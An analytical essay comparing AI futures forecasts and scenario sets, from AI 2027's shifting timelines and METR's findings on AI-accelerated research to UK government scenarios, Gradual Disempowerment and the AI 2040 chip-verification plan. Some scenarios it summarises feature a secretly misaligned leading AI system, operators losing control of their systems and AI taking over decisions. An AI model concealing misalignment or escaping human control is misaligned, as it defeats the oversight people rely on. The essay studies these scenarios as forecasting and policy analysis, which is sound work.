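By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. The team added a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The team assumed that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift needed for full automation at 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

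The threshold is clearer here, but the starting point is hard to determine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its employees in April 2026 and got an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound. The same formula gives September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and spring 2030 for 1.04.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods themselves. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

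### Away from 2027 and back

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that the articles had compared different statistics. The year 2027 had been the team's mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The articles compared that year with later medians, the dates by which a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving.

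When a forecast has a long tail, its mode and median can be far apart. A forecaster might give 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and 8 percent to 2030, and spread the rest thinly over the following decades. Their most likely year would be 2027, though they would give it an 80 percent chance of being wrong, and their median would be 2030. But a story has to happen in one particular year, and readers see only that year. Lifland said on AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had changed.

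The table gives the two forecasters' median dates for AGI, which moved later after publication. The April 2026 entries follow from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
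| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, Lifland moved his dates later, partly because the first model was corrected and partly because it was replaced. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) came with a warning not to trust it, or any other model, completely. The reversal in April 2026 followed new test results. Time horizons had kept doubling at the faster rate, and Anthropic's newest model impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one.

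The team also compared the story's numbers for 2025 with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The story predicted that AI systems would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the story sets in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The estimate of the pace rose to about 75 percent in July 2026 and to between 70 and 90 percent in August.

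Grading of this kind is also extrapolation, because it assumes that the story has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. That assumption had already failed for some of the political events. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, but by August the team judged that this had probably not happened.

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

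Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Three months earlier, their model had given such a speedup by November less than a 4 percent chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

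The forecast came back to 2027, but for a different milestone. The team's methods also gave different dates. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, in a straight line gave July or September. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He points out that in exponential processes, small differences in acceleration become large differences in dates.

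Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later between publication and January 2026, and then the team shifted back toward earlier dates in ten months. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but one report on one company moved the whole team, which suggests that the earlier data had left the slope of the curve very uncertain.

The curve also gives little guidance about what happens once AI does all the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the November findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress until they reach superintelligence. An explosion would require each improvement to speed up the next enough to keep progress accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. The data come from years when people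 still did much of the work.

### Drift without a graph

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) bases its projection on incentives rather than on the curves that Aschenbrenner extrapolates. It describes a danger that could come from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", even without any single transformative advance in what AI can do.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People who can quit, stop buying or refuse to cooperate have influence even when nobody asks for their opinion.

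In the economy, AI systems become better than human experts and cheaper to employ. A company that replaces its staff gains an advantage, so its competitors have to do the same. AI first takes over the work and then more and more of the decisions, because a manager who insists on checking everything slows the company down. People lose their wages and the influence they had as workers and customers.

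In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to. The ideas that suit this environment then spread, possibly because they exploit human weaknesses. In politics, governments hand administration and security to AI because it works well. The result is an effective state that no longer depends on its citizens' participation.

Each of these areas would normally help correct the others. Voters who lost their jobs could demand a share of the profits, for instance. But they would form their opinions in a culture that AI had largely produced, and appeal to a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. At some point the loss of influence becomes practically irreversible, although nobody has decided on it and most of the people involved have made choices that were reasonable for them at the time.

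*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the process to a shorter causal chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This chain is easier to diagram, but a government could interrupt it by paying everyone an income. In the original argument, that remedy is unreliable because the government is one of the institutions that humans are gradually losing control of.

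Kulveit and colleagues think people can prevent this outcome. They call for research, regulation, international coordination and major changes in society, all of which take deliberate effort, whereas the drift can continue without any. Their argument has no dates, so nobody can grade it the way the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, or tell whether disempowerment is ahead of schedule.

### Would people put up with it?

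In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios extend technical and economic trends but keep people's attitudes as they are today. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption add up until society collapses. In both, the feedback loops only make matters worse, and the public barely notices what is happening and hardly organizes against it.

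He describes several ways society might change course. What people believe about a technology affects how they act and can therefore change what happens, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Groups that lose from AI may organize, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023 to demand protective rules, while people whose income depends on AI organize to defend it. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different results in each. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, and others will resent being steered by them.

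From this, Jedlička develops the idea of a social singularity, a break in society's development that comes from the expectation of superhuman AI, possibly before such AI exists. If enough people believe superhuman AI is near, their reaction can redirect or even stop the technology.

Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less than they first appear to. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but mechanization continued, and Jedlička notes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The British Gauge Act of 1846, another of his examples, settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. It influenced what kind of railways Britain got but not whether it got any. These cases refute strict technological determinism by showing that politics shapes a technology, but it would take stronger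 examples to show that politics can reverse a trend in who holds power.

The deeper disagreement is about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and in the drift argument that need disappears. Jedlička reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to keep a potential revolution in check. He answers that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organize than earlier ones were. Both could be right about different years, since opposition that forms while companies still depend on human labor could use strikes effectively. Neither paper estimates how long that dependence will last.

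Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order. His case is therefore stronger against a smooth path to disempowerment than against disempowerment as the outcome. He would replace the single trend with branching futures, some of which still end in disempowerment.

### Electricity as the precedent

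A trend framing can be undramatic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also describes a continuation, but of a different history. The two computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are still normal technologies in their sense. In a set of slides with the same title, based on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

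The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about the reference class, the past cases used as a guide to the new one. A forecaster who looks to earlier AI models sees effective compute growing tenfold every year, while one who looks to earlier general-purpose technologies sees slow adoption, because factories had to be redesigned, staff needed training, and laws took years to write. The review of his essay in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, stresses that buying more chips can't speed up this process. It concludes from the slow pace that safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature now, because they would probably address the wrong problems.

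In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, which makes the essay an unusual kind of trend framing. They argue that the social effects of a technology come from complicated interactions with people and aren't predictable from the technology alone. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely expected manipulation of elections did not happen. They extend a trend in the speed of adoption but leave open much of what adoption will bring.

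*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could arrive slowly and still be unlike any earlier technology, so gradual effects don't prove that electricity is the right precedent. This seems correct, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an example. A society could take decades to adopt AI, with all the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and still lose control at the end. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond but doesn't guarantee that they will.

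The precedent also fits some parts of the economy better than others. A hospital adopting AI has to deal with patients, regulators and old computer systems. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI is both the developer and the customer, so it can avoid most of these obstacles. How quickly hospitals adopt AI is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI research will progress, and vice versa. The METR findings about Anthropic are evidence against a slow trend mainly inside AI companies, where the *AI 2027* scenario most depends on speed.

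### When "if this continues" becomes "this will happen"

Every extrapolation has a condition attached. Lifland and Jurkovic spelled theirs out in 2025: no large catastrophe, no major disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. Taking away the condition changes the forecast, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60 percent chance of arriving by a certain date if development continues at full speed, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If the chance of full speed is 70 percent, the overall probability is

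0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45.

"This will probably happen if nobody intervenes" has become "this will probably not happen", with no change of opinion about the technology.

Forecasters, like readers, can lose track of the condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates assumed development at full speed. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the team hadn't thought much about the issue and some members were assuming the opposite. From then on, all its forecasts would assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes them easier to interpret, but they are no longer forecasts of what will happen.

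The distinction can quickly disappear again, as it does in the November post by Lifland and colleagues. Its title says that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 after all, but leaves out the condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They state that condition in the text, and then urge the industry to pause, which would make it false.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend conditional forecasting questions, such as how the expected dates would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. An official can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues also advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimizing for a single date, much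 as armies prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

An author can justify dropping the "if" only with an argument for why nobody will stop the trend. In *AI 2027*, the reason is competition, since each side fears that the other will overtake it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the institutions that could intervene are losing their reasons to do so. A fitted curve provides no such argument, because it is based on a period when companies were free to build as fast as they could, and it doesn't show how hard it would be for a government to stop them.

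Warnings are a further complication, because they can help to prevent what they predict. Jedlička expects the idea of a technological singularity to have this effect, since it may mobilize the people who stop one from happening. The extrapolation assumes that AI companies do not pause in early 2027, so a missed date would be evidence against it only if they had carried on.

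## The future as an open set of possibilities

An extrapolation requires justifying one particular future, whereas an open set of scenarios presents several without favoring any of them. But every additional uncertainty multiplies the number of possible futures, so the set has to leave out nearly all of them.

### From a list of drivers to five stories

Scenario writers usually start by listing drivers, meaning anything that could change the course of events, such as the supply of chips, public opinion or a war. They pick out the critical uncertainties, give each a few possible states, and list every combination of those states. They then discard the combinations that contradict themselves and write up a handful of the rest.

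The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is based on work done quickly in 2023 so that the results could feed into the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted that November. Developed with help from more than 70 experts, it identifies five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

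To narrow down the 32 combinations, the British team used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many factors that nobody can quantify. Experts judge whether each pair of outcomes from different factors could occur together. Five factors with two outcomes each make 40 pairs, and ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it. As an invented example, suppose the experts decide that weak AI can't go with very heavy use. That removes 8 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary in 2³ = 8 ways. If they also decide that unsafe AI can't go with close international cooperation, that rules out another 8, but 2 of those are already gone, so 18 remain. The British team got down to 13, and the experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

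A combination can be excluded because it is impossible, because none of the participants could see how it might come about, or because another combination seemed likely to make a better exercise. Only the first reason limits what could happen in the future.

### The 2026 update

The text of the scenarios was more than a year old when they appeared in April 2025. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set, also for 2030. It now uses six critical uncertainties and scores each from 1 to 5. The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and a 5 for cooperation still includes strategic rivalry and military AI. A high score for labor displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

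| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of chips, data and new ideas, and most organizations keep AI under tight control. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. This helps small businesses as well as criminals, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems.

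Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and in both, AI can do most of a remote office worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, shortages of computing power, legal requirements and people's preferences keep humans involved in most work, unemployment stays stable, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply nearly everyone with AI, and businesses replace staff as fast as they can. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, consumers spend less, and profits leave the country, so British growth falls. This pair is the best case for treating the future as an open set of possibilities, because a forecaster who predicted AI's abilities in 2030 perfectly still might not know whether to expect a boom or a slump.

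Take-Off is close to the race ending of *AI 2027*. AI systems automate AI research, the United States and China race, and the leading system is secretly misaligned. There is also a leaked memo, which people dismiss under competitive pressure.

The Government Office for Science kept the themes of most of its earlier scenarios. It separated labor displacement from adoption, because how many people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. It lowered capability from 3 to 1 in the scenario about open models, formerly called AI "Wild West", and raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the one about unemployment. It also added Augmented Growth, a fairly good future, to balance risks and opportunities better. In 2023 the office had deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of its experts thought that good outcomes would require government action.

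To make room for it, the office merged two of the old scenarios into Take-Off. In both, AI had the top score for capability. In one, AI was unsafe, open to everyone and not much used. In the other, a few companies controlled it, people used it everywhere, and safety scored 4. The office explains that the two overlapped and that both already included the risk of misaligned AI. But the 2023 set let officials compare extremely capable AI that was fairly safe with extremely capable AI that was dangerous, and the 2026 set doesn't, because its most capable AI is always dangerous.

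### Most combinations go untold

If each of the six factors could be low, middle or high, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The office's five-point scale gives 5⁶ = 15,625. The office describes five of them, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has only ten endings, two for each of its five scenarios.

These figures overstate the omission, because many of the combinations are nearly identical. A world that scores 3 for adoption probably needs much the same policies as one that scores 4. Counting pairs of factors is fairer. The six factors form 15 pairs. If we group scores into low (1 or 2), middle (3) and high (4 or 5), each pair can take nine forms, such as high capability with low security, which makes 135 pairings in total. The five British scenarios contain 62 of them, a little under half. Five scenarios could contain at most 75, and covering all 135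 would take at least nine scenarios.

Some of the missing pairings would matter a great deal to a government. No scenario pairs high capability with high security, with close cooperation, or with low adoption. The office generally assumes that people will use better AI more, but accepts that laws, costs or habits could keep use of highly capable AI low.

The other two gaps probably have to do with how the Government Office for Science thinks its factors are connected. Its glossary calls for uncertainties that are independent of each other, but an annex lists ways they depend on each other. Higher capability tends to go with concentrated access, because only the richest companies can afford the computing power. It also tends to go with lower security, because safety work lags behind, and with less cooperation, because countries race. The Take-Off scenario follows all three trends. These connections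 are believable, but they mean that the most dramatic scenario in a set that looks open has a trend framing. The annex also mentions that very capable AI might push countries to cooperate, but none of the five scenarios explores that possibility.

### What "policy off" leaves out

The office's scenarios leave out British policy, a rule it called "policy off" in 2023 and kept in 2026. A scenario that already included a British tax on AI profits, for example, couldn't help officials find out whether they need one. The office doesn't regard the assumption as realistic, and in the first set it said a future in which the government does nothing until 2030 was implausible.

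All five futures therefore depend on Britain taking no action, much as the AI Futures Project's dates depend on development at full speed. Other governments can act. In Take-Off, for instance, the US government brings the leading American companies into a public-private partnership, and China nationalizes its AI sector. The condition is also hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so it has presumably acted by joining the agreement.

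The annex extends the condition. In the futures with high adoption and displacement, the Government Office for Science assumes that no regulation, major redistribution of income or public backlash has stopped AI from spreading, and it adds that this holds for every scenario. Protesters and populist parties appear in several scenarios but never win. The argument for leaving out British policy doesn't cover this assumption, because a backlash is something that could happen to officials, like a shortage of chips, rather than a policy they want to test. Jedlička's objection to gradual disempowerment, that people may not put up with it, applies here too.

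### One dimension at the OECD

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, covers only how far AI's abilities may advance by the end of the decade. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios mostly leave aside AI's potential impacts, but the OECD presents them on its page for the paper as a baseline for studying those impacts.

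The paper measures AI against nine human abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, they stay there. If it accelerates, they reach 5 on seven scales and 4 on the two that involve bodies and robots. Nine scales with five levels allow nearly two million combinations of scores. Hobbs and his coauthors reduce these to four by assuming that the abilities keep improving at roughly the same rates relative to one another. They then loosen this assumption in eight variants, including one in which AI gets better at solving coding and mathematics problems while its other abilities stay the same, and another in which it becomes superintelligent.

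Scenarios that vary along a single dimension are easier to argue about, because a critic can dispute the evidence or the precedent for each one without first untangling six factors. Each scenario comes with evidence for and against it and a precedent. One precedent is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots. Another is the cost of sequencing DNA, which fell at an accelerating rate for two decades.

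The drawback is that very different worlds end up in the same scenario. Hobbs and colleagues note that progress could stall because the technology reaches its limits, investors pull out, the public is wary, or governments intervene. A finance minister would face a different problem in each case. The British scenarios separate some of these causes. In Slow Burn, progress slows mainly for technical reasons, and in Open Frontier it slows because a geopolitical conflict has cut off the supply of chips.

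*AI Scenarios for Europe*, from Germany's appliedAI Institute, presents three projections that differ only in the speed of progress. They stop after three years because, according to the institute, uncertainty beyond that point makes this kind of planning useless. The institute recommends revisiting the assumptions every year.

The OECD's lowest scenario aged quickly, which suggests that this is good advice. The OECD used information up to October 2025. To describe a stall, it doubled AI's time horizons at a 50 percent success rate, which gave four hours for software engineering in mid-2030. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. Progress could still stall, but from a much higher level.

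AI progress does not stall in any of the British scenarios, since even the lowest capability score means substantial improvement. The office's first key finding, that AI capabilities will continue to increase, may well be right, but no combination of scores could have contradicted it.

### Adding futures by hand

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, published *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios meant as alternatives to the few trajectories that, according to the institute, public debate keeps returning to, with artificial general intelligence, short timelines or centralized control. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed about two dozen experts and wrote the scenarios. In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems with limited agency, which assist them instead of acting on their own. In the d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration)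 pathway, communities use technology to become more resilient. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* sets both scenarios in the years to 2035 and invites readers to criticize and stress-test them.

Tool AI shows that a grid of uncertainties can leave out a possible future. Its closest match on the British grid would be high capability with low adoption, because the adoption score includes how much autonomy people allow AI, but no scenario has that combination. Even a scenario that did would describe users restricting a system that could act alone, whereas Tool AI is about developers who choose not to build such a system. A grid can have an axis for that choice only if the choice is on the list of uncertainties from the start.

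One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned both pathways. He doubted several details of d/acc, arguing that batteries are still too expensive to store days' worth of power and that growing food in containers under artificial light wastes energy. He was also surprised that nearly every expert interviewed for the Tool AI pathway preferred that future, at least in the near term. In his own survey on the forum, only one of 39 votes had gone to a ban on AI agents. Someone from the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave people free to develop more general systems later, and that they might have reacted differently to a permanent ban. Tool AI may therefore be a stage on the way to one of the other futures. If so, it differs from the British scenarios, which describe the state of the world in 2030.

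The pathways also depend heavily on what people decide. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025) presents them as alternatives to a "default race toward AGI". They add variety to the AI futures available to the public, but on their own they are closer to a choice framing, in which the race is what happens if nobody chooses otherwise.

Every set described so far leaves out some possible futures. At the top of the British cooperation scale, countries agree on safety standards but continue to compete and to militarize AI. A joint decision by the American and Chinese governments to hold back superintelligence, the premise of *AI 2040*, would be off the scale. The British office can reasonably reply that it never claimed to be exhaustive, and that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. But this also means that hardly any course of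 events could show the set to be wrong, so nobody will be able to grade it against events as the AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027*.

### The imagination gap

Experts can only vote for futures that someone has thought of. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) found that some kinds of future come to mind much more easily than others. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. They did half of the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, whether or not it was likely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

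Students described bad futures readily and vividly, often by drawing on films. One student just said, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures tended to be short and vague, or to resemble the present with better appliances, such as robots that cook and clean. Most students didn't expect the disasters they described, or placed them 100 to 200 years away. So people can find bad futures easier to picture than good ones without believing that the bad ones will happen.

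Vicsek and Pinter attribute this gap to a shortage of stories. Science fiction provides ready-made plots for catastrophe and very few for success. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. This shows that science fiction comes readily to mind when people think about AI, though interviews can't establish that it causes the gap. Good futures may also be harder to describe because they contain less conflict, as one student suggested, or because people disagree about what would be good.

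The study included no professional scenario writers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to them. The Government Office for Science reported a similar result when it had researchers discuss the 2023 scenarios with members of the public, who could easily imagine the risks but struggled to grasp the opportunities. But the office had already excluded benign futures from the five scenarios they discussed, which may partly explain the result.

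As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, or working backward from a desirable future, in groups that include more than experts. The British office recommends backcasting as one of three ways to use its scenarios, so officials are supposed to write the good future that the set lacks. Like the *AI 2027* team with its slowdown ending, they will find it easy to overlook how much luck the path requires once the ending is fixed.

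### Scenarios without odds

Neither the British Government Office for Science nor the OECD team gives probabilities for its scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts them outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. The OECD team considers it difficult to assign likelihoods accurately and concludes that the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out any of its four scenarios.

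One objection to leaving out probabilities is that readers will supply their own, and that five stories of similar length suggest a one in five chance for each. Suppose a ministry could spend £100 million now on a retraining program that would save £300 million if AI displaces large numbers of workers and nothing otherwise. The program is worth its cost if the probability of mass displacement is above one third. Displacement scores 4 or 5 in two of the five British scenarios, or 40 percent, so an official who simply counts scenarios will approve the money. If the office had added two more scenarios with little displacement, the share would have been two in seven, or 29 percent, and the same official would have refused. The number of scenarios on each side depends on what their writers found informative and doesn't measure how likely each outcome is.

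Foresight practitioners reply that the scenarios are meant for testing policies, and that this official is misusing them by treating them as a basis for bets. The office recommends that officials ask how a plan would fare in each future and change it where it fails. It also recommends that they decide which developments to monitor, so that they notice early which way events are heading.

The invented program shows why this can work. Suppose that the ministry finds, after testing its plan against all five futures, that it could spend £10 million on preparations now and the £100 million only if displacement begins. It would then gain £190 million in a future with mass displacement and lose £10 million in any other. If p is the probability of mass displacement, the new plan is worthwhile when

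190 × p > 10 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above 5 percent. Officials who put the probability at 10 percent and at 60 percent would have quarreled over the original plan, but they can agree on this one. They still need a rough idea of the odds, though a far less exact one. The answer is weaker where a government can't wait and see. A power station or a treaty takes years, and preparing for one future may use up the money for another.

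The scenario sets also contain unacknowledged judgments of likelihood. Discarding a combination as implausible means giving it a probability close to zero. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated toward 2030. In its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the top, so the office evidently considers that scenario less likely than the others, at least in this respect. It also wants officials to ask whether their proposals make certain scenarios more likely, which they can hardly do without thinking about probabilities.

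Hobbs and colleagues are more open about this. They asked nine experts what level of AI they expected in 2030, and the answers matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. According to the paper, at least some algorithmic innovations are also likely to improve AI before 2030, which is evidence against a stall. The full paper therefore shows that the four scenarios are not equally likely, but its summary presents them side by side as plausible futures.

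Giving each scenario a percentage would also cause problems, because a detailed story such as Take-Off has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. A probability would make more sense for a broad class of futures, such as those in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything by 2030, or for a single event that people can check. The Foresight Institute took the second approach. It gave no odds for its two pathways, but it worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to publish questions about important milestones in each and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Readers can then see how likely others consider these milestones.

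Users of the British scenarios have also made their own judgments about likelihood. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning, it treated highly capable AI as a given and worked only with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question for health care was now how Britain would use and govern advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but it excluded both scenarios in which progress slows, based on a judgment about likelihood that had been deliberately left out of the original set.

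## Prediction, recommendation or exploration

A set of scenarios can be presented as a prediction of what will happen, a recommendation of what people should do, or an exploration of what could happen. This is the set's claimed status. The Government Office for Science presented its set as an exploration, designed for testing and developing policies, and made no claim about which future was likely. The British health department then used the set partly as a forecast by dropping both scenarios with slow progress.

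A scenario can be offered as a prediction, a recommendation or an exploration, whatever its framing. The invented story about the company directors' vote, for example, frames the future as a choice. An analyst who expects real directors to stop could publish it as a prediction. A campaigner could publish it to persuade them to stop, and a teacher could give it to a class to find out what the students would do. Trend scenarios vary in the same way. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would keep improving along his trend lines, while the OECD included continued progress as one of four possibilities.

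What counts against a text depends on whether it is a prediction, a recommendation or an exploration. Events can refute a prediction, but not a recommendation that nobody followed. Critics can still argue that following the recommendation would be impossible or would make things worse. An exploration fails if its users learn nothing from it, even if one of its futures comes true.

A single text can mix exploration, recommendation and prediction. *The future of AI*, a web page by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), says the think tank chose its five scenarios partly to provoke thought and not only because they were plausible. It then lists areas where society will need more resilience as AI advances at an unprecedented pace. This recommendation relies on a prediction of rapid progress, which fits poorly with a set of scenarios that includes a new AI winter.

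### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the clearest recommendation among the main documents. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and its five other authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028. In 2029 the new president proposes that the United States and China slow down together, and China agrees. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China's leaders agree because they also fear social disruption and can't rule out an existential risk. He adds that an enforced tie would suit them because they are losing the race.

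Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on counting chips. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which come from a few factories and fill datacenters that are hard to hide. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for executives, describes the procedure. Companies that have bought at least the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power, and each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. Meanwhile, all new training stops, but existing models keep serving customers in datacenters fitted with devices that detect training.

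Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Countries slow AI development whenever they need more time to make it safe.
- Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Many companies in many countries get access to the most advanced AI.
- Progress has to be reversible.

The last principle explains the strangest part of the plan. By 2035 the world has far more computing power than when the deal began, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the old one. The United States therefore builds its new datacenters in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal breaks down, each country destroys its own chips rather than let the other side have them. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. The same principle explains why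 the plan favors progress through more chips over better algorithms, since nobody can take back a leaked algorithm.

The slowdown is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion, as the economy still grows by about 50 percent in 2032. In 2035, when AI equals the best human experts in every field, the countries stop making it more capable and use it for alignment research. They resume development towards superintelligence in 2040.

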